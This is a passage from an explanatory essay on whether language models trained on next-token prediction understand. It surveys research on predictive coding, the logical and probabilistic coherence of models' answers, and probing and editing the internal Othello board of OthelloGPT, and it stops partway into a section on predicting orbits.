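Many abilities are much more useful for predicting text than factoring is. Keeping track of who is speaking helps with almost every story, and even doing so imperfectly helps a little. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, describes a model that Alec Radford of OpenAI trained in 2017 to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. To do this, the model learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones as well as the best systems of the time. Recognizing a reviewer's mood helps because it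 affects words throughout the review. Solving the murder mystery falls between factoring and these abilities in usefulness. With ten equally likely suspects, it saves only 3.3 bits in a whole novel, but the ability to draw conclusions from evidence also helps with many other texts.

### Perfect prediction and actual models

The argument combines two claims. The first is that a system too small to store the answers would need understanding to predict text perfectly, meaning with the lowest loss the data allows. The second is that existing language models do understand. The examples support the first claim well, if understanding means having an internal model of the relevant regularities.

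The second claim doesn't follow. A reply to Yudkowsky describes a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly requires breaking the code, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem. But a player who guesses at random still wins a third of the time, without any skill at codebreaking. So we can infer little about someone's ability at a task they do imperfectly from how hard it is to do perfectly. Yudkowsky accepted that the models of 2023 were still below human level in many ways. He claimed that the training task does not limit models to human intelligence, and he seems to be right.

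One also can't tell from a low average loss how a model achieved it. One model, for example, learned to predict orbits without learning the law of gravitation. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the position followed by the moves. Working back from a position to the moves is harder, and models trained in that order had a higher loss, but with enough computation they learned more structure. After further training, they were as good as the other models at chess puzzles and much better at judging who was ahead. With little computation the difference disappeared, probably because both kinds of model had learned only surface patterns.

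Sutskever later said in a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that trained models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Models have improved a great deal since then, but partly through reinforcement learning, so their successes can't show what prediction alone achieves.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) observe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that pre-training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world or to be truthful. It rewards plausible continuations, so if most writers repeat a myth, a good predictor will predict the myth. But representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text. Some grasp of physics, for instance, helps a model continue a physics textbook accurately. On this view, the training objective doesn't determine how a model makes its predictions, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

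In the published version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study that did this. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences produced by hidden processes. The geometry of the networks' internal activity matched what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state. So training on outputs alone can produce an internal model of the process that produced them, at least when that process is simple and produces all the data.

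### Levels of optimization

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" confuse levels of optimization. An optimization process is one that repeatedly adjusts something to do better by some measure. Alexander's comparison between training and evolution is part of a longer parallel between people and models:

| Level | In a person | In a language model |
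|---|---|---|
| What designed the learner | Evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction | AI companies, which seek profit |
| How it learns | By predicting the next sensory input | By predicting the next token |
| What learning builds | A model of the world and ordinary ways of thinking | Probably a model of the world too |
| How the hardware carries this out | For example, doughnut-shaped patterns in the activity of cells that track location | For example, spiral curves in a six-dimensional space |

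Someone who meets a tiger can predict that it will pounce because they know things about tigers. The brain may have acquired this knowledge by learning to predict sensory input, but it is still real knowledge. Alexander thinks a model could likewise acquire real knowledge by learning to predict text.

Research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width found that the model does this kind of next-token prediction by counting and comparing. The model has to track how many characters are already on the current line. It represents that count as a position along a spiral curve in six dimensions, and it compares quantities by rotating one curve relative to another. The curve needs fewer dimensions than a separate internal feature for each possible count, which would take a hundred features for a line of a hundred characters, and it is more precise than a single number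 that rises with the count.

Grzankowski and colleagues add that one could also call a model "just a number cruncher". People prefer "next-token predictor" because it reflects what training rewarded. Grzankowski and colleagues think the same reasoning should lead us to consider what else the system does.

Alexander also suggests that what goes on inside a model resembles normal thinking, but the parallel supports this claim less strongly. We already know that people can think, whatever process shaped their brains, while whether language models can is still disputed. The line-break research found a real mechanism, but it only counts characters.

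### How good is the comparison with the brain?

Alexander describes predictive coding as the brain's most powerful learning algorithm. In this theory, higher levels of the brain send predictions down to lower levels, the lower levels send back the errors, and the brain adjusts itself to reduce them. Shipp (2024), in *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry*, explains that different kinds of neurons carry the predictions, signal the errors, and control how strongly the errors count.

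Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Adaptation of the inferior temporal neurons and efficient visual processing* describes an early artificial network of this design. After training on natural images, it developed units that responded to parts of an image much as neurons in the brain's first visual area do. Neurons also tend to respond less to repeated images, as the theory predicts, though fatigue could have the same effect. *Violated predictions enhance the representational fidelity of visual features in perception* reports broad agreement that unexpected stimuli increase brain activity, but it is less clear how they change its pattern.

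The usual experiment plays a series of identical sounds and then a different one. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* explains that the results are hard to interpret because the response to the different sound mixes a possible prediction-error signal with the ordinary response to a sound. A better test leaves out an expected sound, so there is nothing to hear. Some neurons in the auditory cortex respond to the silence, which is hard to explain unless the brain was expecting something.

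The evidence is less settled for language, the closest parallel to a language model. Predictable words are easier to read, but *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability* notes that different methods give conflicting results about where and when predictability has its effect. There is good evidence that brains make predictions, but much less that prediction error drives most of their learning. Alexander's parallel between how brains and language models learn is therefore a hypothesis. His main point would hold even if the hypothesis were false, because the comparison with evolution doesn't depend on it.

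Brains also act, and *Predictive coding and attention in developmental cognitive neuroscience* mentions a long-standing idea from research on movement that the brain predicts the sensory effects of its own movements and corrects them accordingly. In pre-training, a language model's predictions have no effect on the text, which someone has already written. This limits what it can learn about causes. A person can learn from watching a barometer that a falling needle precedes a storm, and can then push the needle down and find that this doesn't bring rain. A model can learn about causes secondhand, because text contains many reports of experiments. But it can't choose an experiment to settle a question the text leaves open, unless developers later give it tools or train it on the results of its own attempts.

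Acting also matters to whether a model has beliefs and desires, since most philosophical theories tie these to dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein think that writing text can count as acting, because a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs and desires. They are more worried that small changes in the prompt can greatly change a model's output, which makes it hard to attribute stable goals to the model, and they regard the evidence as inconclusive. But a system without stable goals might still understand arithmetic, so this doubt doesn't settle whether prediction can produce understanding.

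## Whether logical coherence is the same as intelligence

A small change in a prompt can change a language model's answer, even when the logic of the question stays the same. Many critics take the resulting contradictions as evidence that models don't reason. Højer gave this criticism a formal basis in November 2025. He treats logic as part of reasoning, and reasoning as a key criterion for intelligence, so a lack of coherence would count against a model having either reasoning or intelligence.

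### A language model as a Markov kernel

To describe a language model as a Markov chain, Højer uses a Markov kernel. This is a fixed rule, written κ (the Greek letter kappa), that takes the current context and assigns a probability to every possible next token:

κ(next token | context)

The program applies κ from scratch for each token. If "sat" is the most probable token after "The cat", a model that always picks the most probable token ends up with the same text whether the prompt was "The cat" or "The cat sat".

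Nobody writes rules of logic into κ, so Højer holds that the only logic in a model's output is "the logic of the data". He says that models make inferences in the statistician's sense, generalizing from a sample, and he would like researchers to say "inference" instead of "reasoning".

### Two measures of coherence

For ε, the largest gap between a model's predictions for logically equivalent prompts, Højer uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability over all tokens:

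d = ½ × Σ |κ(token | wording 1) − κ(token | wording 2)|

The distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. His other measure, δ, is the most that the probability of a valid conclusion falls below 1.

Suppose the prompt is "If it is raining, the ground is wet. It is raining. Is the ground wet?" and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1. Someone then replaces the first sentence with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining", which is logically equivalent. Now "Yes" gets 0.7 and "No" gets 0.3. The distance is

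½ × (|0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|) = 0.2

so ε is at least 0.2 for this model. The valid conclusion falls short of 1 by 0.1 in the original wording and by 0.3 in the new one. Højer wants the conclusion to survive rewording, so δ is at least 0.3.

A model that gave "Yes" a probability of 0.2 in both wordings would be perfectly steady, with an ε of 0, but wrong, with a δ of 0.8. A small δ, however, guarantees a small ε, because if the valid conclusion gets a probability of at least 1 − δ in every wording, no two of the predictions can be more than δ apart. A small δ is therefore the better sign of logic. The distance is also a flawed measure of contradiction, because a model that answered "Yes" to one wording and "Correct" to the other would score the maximum of 1 even though the two answers agree.

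### Why the Markov description doesn't exclude reasoning

A flawless multiplication program also fits the Markov description, as does any computer with finite memory. Without keystrokes or other input, a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory moves by a fixed rule among about 2 to the power of 137 billion possible states. That laptop could run a proof checker, a program that applies explicit rules of logic to confirm that each line of a proof follows from earlier lines.

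Højer accepts that a transformer computes its probabilities very differently from a table, and that a chain of thought lets it compute things it otherwise couldn't. He replies that the model still optimizes for the most likely next token. However, that objective doesn't determine how the model computes its predictions.

He is more convincing when he says that nothing guarantees consistency. The loss scores each token in the context where it appeared, and never compares a model's answers to two wordings of a question. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows that with some data even a perfect predictor would be inconsistent. For example, suppose two authors each wrote half of a collection of texts. One always asserts a certain claim and writes formally 80 percent of the time. The other always denies it and writes casually 80 percent of the time. After a formal question, the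 perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.8, because the style suggests the first author, but after a casual question it gives 0.2.

If these probabilities were prices for a ticket that pays a dollar when the claim is true, a trader could buy the ticket for 20 cents by asking casually, sell it for 80 cents by asking formally, and gain 60 cents whether or not the claim was true. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, since 0.8 and 0.2 are the predictions that minimize the loss. As Dragonevskiy acknowledges, these predictions are not mistaken, because style is evidence of who is writing. The problem arises when people treat predictions of what an author would write as probabilities that the claim is true.

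This result applies to pre-training, and later training could in principle reward a model for giving the same answer in both styles. The lack of a guarantee of coherence doesn't show that models don't reason, because people have no such guarantee either. But it does mean we have to measure coherence rather than assume it.

### Whether coherence norms apply to language models

A contradiction might not be a fault in a language model. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of a standard that applies to them, while a toaster is arational because the standard doesn't apply to it.

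They argue that a base model is arational too, even if it represents the world. A belief is defective if it is false. Other mental states, such as imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, are no worse for being false. The internal states of a base model serve to match the training text, so a false but simple picture of the world would not be defective if it helped the model match the text better. The text also contradicts itself in countless places, so an accurate model of it should too. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

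Post-training can change this, according to Hofweber and colleagues. When human raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states acquire the further job of getting things right, and they may then count as beliefs. To say how strongly a model believes a claim p, they ask it "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing and all the ways of disagreeing:

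credence(p) = agree / (agree + disagree)

If a model assigns probability 0.6 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.2 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.2 to evasive answers, its credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This formula counts "Yes" and "Correct" together, so it avoids the flaw in the distance measure.

They then borrow an argument from the philosopher James Joyce for why credences should obey the laws of probability. The argument uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared distance of each credence from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.70 that it will rain and 0.60 that it won't. Lowering each by 0.15 makes them sum to 1, as they should.

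| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.450 | 0.650 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The coherent pair is more accurate whatever the weather. Joyce proved in 1998 that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible case, so anything that aims at the truth has a reason to be coherent.

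The step from reward to aim is the weakest because, as Hofweber and colleagues admit, raters can only reward what they believe to be true. They also point out that the norm is hard to test, since a chatbot that contradicts itself may be failing at truthfulness or succeeding at its earlier task of modeling contradictory text. Højer could accept their view of base models, since a system that is arational isn't reasoning. But on their view, a chatbot's contradictions show that it is reasoning badly, if it is reasoning, not that it can't reason.

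### Probabilities that should add up

Researchers can test coherence without knowing any right answers. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They asked about each event and each combination separately, and put the answers into sums that must equal zero, such as

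P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

When psychologists ask people such questions, the first sum averages near zero, but the second is too high. The second sum has two positive terms and only one negative, and sums with a larger surplus of positive terms have larger errors. All four models showed the same pattern. The larger models had smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

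One explanation of the human pattern is that people imagine a few cases and then adjust their estimate toward 0.5. With eight imagined cases and a mild adjustment, a true probability of θ becomes, on average, (8θ + 1) / 10. If the true values in the second sum are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the judged values are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the sum is 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10 instead of zero. In the first sum, the adjustments cancel out. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that training on next-token prediction leads models to do something similar. This is speculative because, as they note, answering 0.5 to every question would produce the same kind of pattern.

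More recent results depend heavily on the model and on how researchers extract a probability from it. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked models whether a text had a certain label and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to 1. When they read the probabilities from the first token of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with its chain of thought turned off, the sums differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model rejected both the statement and its negation. When the same model wrote out its probabilities instead, the average difference was 0.122. For Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, it was 0.064. Li and colleagues report that another team found GPT-5 passes this kind of test almost perfectly.

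Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for every inconsistency in a set of forecasts at once. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and a classic theorem holds that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, with each question in a fresh session. In one case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either of the two. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. A trader who bet a third of a dollar on each of the separate events and a third against the combined one would make about 1.1 cents for certain.

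Across the models, this guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 to 20 percent of the amount staked. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold, and relevant information, such as a news headline about the company, could also increase it, though by less. The test is demanding because a model in a fresh session can't see its other answers. A person who answered the same questions on different days would probably fail it too.

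### The same problem in a different form

Other tests check whether a model that solves a problem once can solve it again in another form. In *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o 400 grid puzzles, each of which required it to work out a rule from a few examples. It solved 83 of them in at least one of five attempts. For each solved puzzle, they then generated 100 new examples that followed the same rule. GPT-4o got fewer than 10 percent of the new examples right on more than half of these puzzles, and more than 60 percent right on only eight. In 35 of the 83 original solutions, the method the model described could not have produced its correct answer.

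Selection may explain part of this drop. A puzzle counted as solved after one success in five tries, so the 83 probably include some lucky hits. The puzzles had also been public for years. But luck can hardly account for the explanations that didn't match the answers. GPT-4o is also far behind current models.

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) comes closest to measuring what Højer had in mind. Gu and Chen wrote 350 yes-or-no questions, each with four rewordings. Some rewordings changed only the grammar, and others used a logical operation, such as the contrapositive or a double negation. A model passed a set only if it got all five versions right.

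| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

If the rewordings were no harder than the originals and errors were independent, GPT-5.4-mini would have passed about 95 percent of the sets. It was 98.7 percent consistent when the rewording only put the sentence into the passive voice, but 72.4 percent consistent when the rewording used the contrapositive. So the logical operations caused most of the inconsistency. This fits Højer's suspicion that the models' logic follows regularities in wording, at least for a small model that answers without a long chain of thought.

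More reasoning had mixed effects on GPT-5.4. It raised the pass rate on nested negations from 50 to 94 percent, but lowered it on questions about "all" and "some" from 92 to 20 percent, because the model kept answering "Cannot be determined" when the answer was clear. Those failures show excessive caution more than contradiction, but the test counts both. The best score went to o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model older than GPT-5.4. A general account of why models are inconsistent would have to explain why o4-mini did so well.

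### Coherence and intelligence come apart

A proof checker never accepts an invalid step, but it is as narrow as a pocket calculator and can't decide which theorem is worth proving. Coherence can require even less intelligence than that. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly coherent. A system can also avoid contradicting itself by declining to answer. *Coherence Under Commitment* describes a 2026 test of logical reasoning in which one small model would have ranked best if judged only on avoiding contradictions, although it committed to an answer on only 7.4 percent of the questions.

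People show that intelligence doesn't require full coherence. Psychological studies cited by Zhu and Griffiths found that people's probability judgments break the laws of probability in systematic ways, and that people often give a different probability when asked the same question again. These people could still learn, plan and solve unfamiliar problems. No real reasoner can be perfectly coherent either. Checking whether a large set of logically connected probabilities is coherent is an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

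Dragonevskiy nevertheless defines understanding as a degree of coherence: a model understands a set of terms to the extent that no trader of limited skill can make a guaranteed profit from its answers about them. This definition usefully gives both sides of the dispute something to measure. But Dragonevskiy's experiments show that a model can satisfy it without understanding much. Training small models to resist such traders cut their contradictions about negated statements by a factor of about a hundred, but in half of the runs the models ended up giving uninformative answers. Adding a training term that rewarded accurate confidence fixed that problem. A larger model nearly stopped contradicting itself, partly because it had become almost certain about most questions. Dragonevskiy concedes that coherence is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge.

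Even so, coherence and ability often go together. When Andrews and Sarkar ranked their 15 models by coherence and by forecast accuracy, the correlation between the rankings was 0.91. One reason, from Joyce's argument, is that correcting an incoherent set of forecasts can make it more accurate. General ability may also improve both coherence and accuracy. Contradictions are therefore useful evidence of a weakness, particularly on easy questions, but they don't show that a model lacks intelligence.

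### Coherent behavior and judged intelligence

In debates about AI risk, "coherence" often means that a system's behavior consistently serves one set of goals. Someone who resolves to exercise every January and gives up every February is incoherent in this sense, but need not hold contradictory beliefs.

The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) ran a small survey on whether more intelligent things behave more coherently. Volunteers with research backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning listed 60 entities, including animals, well-known people, organizations and AI models. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, which the instructions described in several ways, such as how well the entity's behavior fits "a single fixed utility function" and how far it is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Within each category, entities that ranked higher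 for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, which suggests that they interpreted the coherence question differently from one another. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested that intelligent creatures may look incoherent only because we have trouble working out their plans. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* argued that the survey's instructions did not distinguish having a simple goal from not working against oneself. A thermostat has a simpler goal than Google, but this hardly shows that Google works against itself.

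The post was a response to a follow-up that replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into a consistent part (bias) and a random part (variance):

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has a squared error of 4, but its average answer is right, so its error-incoherence is 1.

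They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more random its errors were. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random than smaller ones' on easy questions, but equally or somewhat more random on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, the total error drops from 10 to 2, but error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

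Critics on LessWrong objected that a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Hägele and colleagues then revised their summary to make clear that they had studied only how a model's errors vary between attempts.

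## Whether a model trained on Othello moves represents the board

Tests of coherence don't show how a model arrives at its answers. Researchers can look for evidence of this in the model's internal activity, which is easier when they know exactly what process produced the training data. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the board game Othello for this reason.

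### The game and the training

Othello has a board of 64 squares and starts with four discs in the center. With letters for rows and numbers for columns, black has D4 and E5, and white has D5 and E4. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own color. The trapped discs then change color. If black opens with C5, it traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. If white replies with C6, it traps the same disc between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. D5 has now changed color twice, but it does not appear in the record of the game so far, which is "C5 C6".

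Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave each of the 60 playable squares its own token and trained an 8-layer transformer with about 25 million parameters to predict the next token. The model was not given the rules or the board, and the tokens did not indicate that C5 is next to C6. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training.

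Othello has far too many possible games for the model to memorize. As a check against memorization, another copy was trained on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and tested on games that did. Its error rate was 0.02 percent.

### Reading the board with a probe

For each move in the record, every layer of the network produces a vector of 512 numbers. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from this vector whether a given square was black, white or empty. A probe is a small predictor, separate from the model, that learns from examples with known answers. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each of the three options and picks the option with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe has an additional layer between the vector and these sums.

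They also probed an untrained network and a model trained on about 112,000 games from human championships. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe could recover nearly the whole board from the activity of the model trained on random games. But this doesn't show that the model uses a board. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe might calculate it from traces of the moves. That explanation is unlikely, because the untrained network's activity also carries traces of the moves, and the same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong when applied to it.

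The other possibility is that the model represents the board but does not use it to predict moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a network whose activity has two parts, one that contains a world model and another that alone determines the output. A probe would find the world model even though it had no effect on the output.

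### Changing the board inside the model

To test whether the model uses its internal board, Li and colleagues changed that board. They gave the model part of a game, chose one square, and adjusted the activity from the fourth layer onward until the probe's output for that square changed. If the model uses the board, its predictions should then match the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

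For a board with ten legal moves, an error was any illegal move among the model's ten most probable moves, or any legal move missing from them. Across 1,000 boards that legal play could reach, the average was 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that at least 94 percent of the boards had no errors.

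The researchers then tested the edit on 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach. The model's predictions averaged 0.06 errors with the edit, against 2.59 without it. This is strong evidence that the model uses its representation of the board, since no game in its training data could have led to these positions. The editing procedure used no information about legal moves. It was designed only to change the probe's output for one square, so the new predictions must come from how the rest of the network uses the information about that square.

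### "Mine" and "yours"

Linear probes performed so poorly that Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes work if they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. These probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy, while linear probes for black and white reached at most 75 percent on the same model.

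A short calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let b be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m × b = 1. Suppose the network stores only m and b. A linear probe has to add them up, with some weights u and v and a constant c, and call the disc black when the total is positive:

u × m + v × b + c

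The disc is black when m and b are both 1 and when they are both −1. The average total over those two cases is c, so c has to be positive. The average over the two cases where the disc is white is also c, so c has to be negative. No weights can satisfy both conditions, even though the network has all the information.

Labeling discs "mine" and "yours" is convenient for the model because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. Black and white seemed natural to people because the discs are those colors. A failed probe therefore shows only that the network doesn't store the information in the form the researchers tried. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) argue in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* that even successful probes ignore the structure that squares and colors have in common when each square has a separate probe.

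The new labels also made editing simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one vector to the activity at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per board, about as few as with the earlier method. They could also erase a disc, with 0.02 errors per board.

### Many partial rules

The transformer has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves in a few steps. It can't update the board after every move, as a person following a game would, because that would take about as many layers as there are moves, and it has 8 layers for games of up to 60 moves.

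The model seems to work out much of the board with many small rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron, identified in 2024, that follows the rule "if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". The rule is sometimes wrong because it ignores the colors of the discs on B4 and C4, and later layers correct the result. It also covers only that line of squares, although the same reasoning would apply anywhere on the board.

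Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the layer they studied most closely, a decision tree with at most four steps explained over 70 percent of the variation in the neuron's activity. The model's predictions stayed accurate when rule-like neurons were replaced with their decision trees, but became much less accurate when the neurons were removed.

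They also switched off the neurons that respond when one particular line of discs makes a move legal. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 29 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent when a different line made the same move legal. So the rules describe what these neurons contribute, but in most cases something else kept the probability up. According to Singh and colleagues, the LessWrong post *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* found circuits that track changes of ownership across the whole board and don't work by local rules. These circuits are one possible explanation for why the probability stayed up.

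The model may not always need the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than it finished computing the board. When few squares are empty, simpler clues may be enough. But editing the model's internal board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler clues.

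The model also assigns more probability to illegal moves late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total rose to about 7 percent by move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01 percent error rate, which counts only the most probable move. But a short program that applied the rules of Othello would assign illegal moves no probability at any stage.

### Whether partial rules make a world model

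The answer depends on whether "world model" refers to what the network represents or to how it computes that representation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use the first sense. They require that a simple function, such as a linear probe, can recover the state of the world from the network's activity. To exclude trivial cases, they add that an equally simple function must not be able to recover the same state from the input or the output, and that the state must affect what the network does. Disc colors appear to meet these conditions, but whether a square is occupied does not, because one can tell by checking whether its token has appeared.

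By this definition, a collection of partial rules can produce a world model, provided they together give the right board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that the Othello model also uses "brittle heuristics", and say that in such cases the world model explains only part of the behavior. This seems a reasonable use of the term. The partial rules are unlike Block's table of conversations because they combine to give correct boards for games the model has never seen.

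In the second sense, the network falls short. The rule about trapping discs is the same everywhere on the board, but the network seems to have learned it separately for many different lines. Nothing suggests that it could apply the rule to a larger board without more training. Freeborn credits the network with an internal model of both the board and the rules, but the evidence for a model of the board is much better.

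Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested the same models only by their behavior. Different openings can lead to the same board, after which the same moves are legal. The model trained on random games treated such openings alike, scoring 0.98 out of 1, but the model trained on championship games scored 0.00. This test may be unfair to the second model. It counts a move as rejected if the model gives it a probability below 1 percent, and a model that imitates experts might give a legal but bad move less than that.

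A second test doesn't have this problem. Vafa and colleagues let each model play out games, but replaced a tenth of its moves with random legal ones. The model trained on random games still finished 97 percent of its games without an illegal move, while the model trained on championship games finished 5 percent. So partial rules can be robust if the training data covers enough unusual positions. The championship model had far fewer games to learn from, and experts rarely play strange moves, so either too little data or too little variety could explain its failure. Even the better model's representation may be tied to its task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which retrained models on new tasks, suggests that they often recover only "enough of" the board to calculate legal moves.

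### Replications

The main finding has held up in other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board's layout and represented it in similar ways. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes a similar result in chess, where researchers could read the pieces from a model's activity and edit them to change its moves.

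In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on two versions of the game at once. In one variant, for example, trapped discs disappear instead of changing color. The models mostly used one shared representation of the board, and vectors found with one game could edit that representation in the other almost as well as the other game's own vectors. In another experiment, the second game had the same rules but different tokens for the squares. The two games' vectors had a similarity of 0.03, where 1 means they point the same way. A rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors. The models had therefore learned a structure that didn't depend on which tokens stood for the squares.

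### From Othello to language

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Othello model as an example of a network with an internal model of something outside itself. The Othello model refutes the claim that a system trained only to predict sequences can learn only which tokens tend to follow which. But it doesn't show that language models represent whatever their texts describe. In Othello, the moves completely determine the board, every game follows the same rules, and every prediction depends on the position. Ordinary text leaves out most of the world and comes from writers who contradict one another, and the next word can often be guessed from the last few. Ordinary text also resembles the championship games more than the randomly generated ones, because people write with a purpose and never write most of the sentences they could.

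Bender and Koller could also accept the result without giving up their argument about meaning. The model recovered how the squares relate to one another, but the moves it was trained on do not identify them as squares on a board or distinguish the board from its mirror image.

The same methods do work on some language models. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg discuss a network that learned to track the mood of Amazon reviews with a single neuron. The network wrote positive reviews when researchers held that neuron at 1 and negative ones when they held it at 0. Other results are harder to interpret. Researchers have extracted the locations of places from language models, but simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of the world. Finding such a map with a probe therefore doesn't show that the network derived it.

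When Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about the seating of three people, GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may do better. Still, one would expect this kind of inconsistency from a model that represents some situations well and others poorly. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that general-purpose systems will have at most "local" world models, each working only for a limited range of inputs.

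## A model that predicts orbits without the law of gravitation

A model can hardly predict legal moves in Othello without tracking the board, but there are two quite different ways to predict where a planet will be. In the early 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse, with the sun at one of the two points that define it. Anyone who knows the ellipse can predict the planet's position very accurately without knowing what keeps it on that path. Decades later, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force:

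F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

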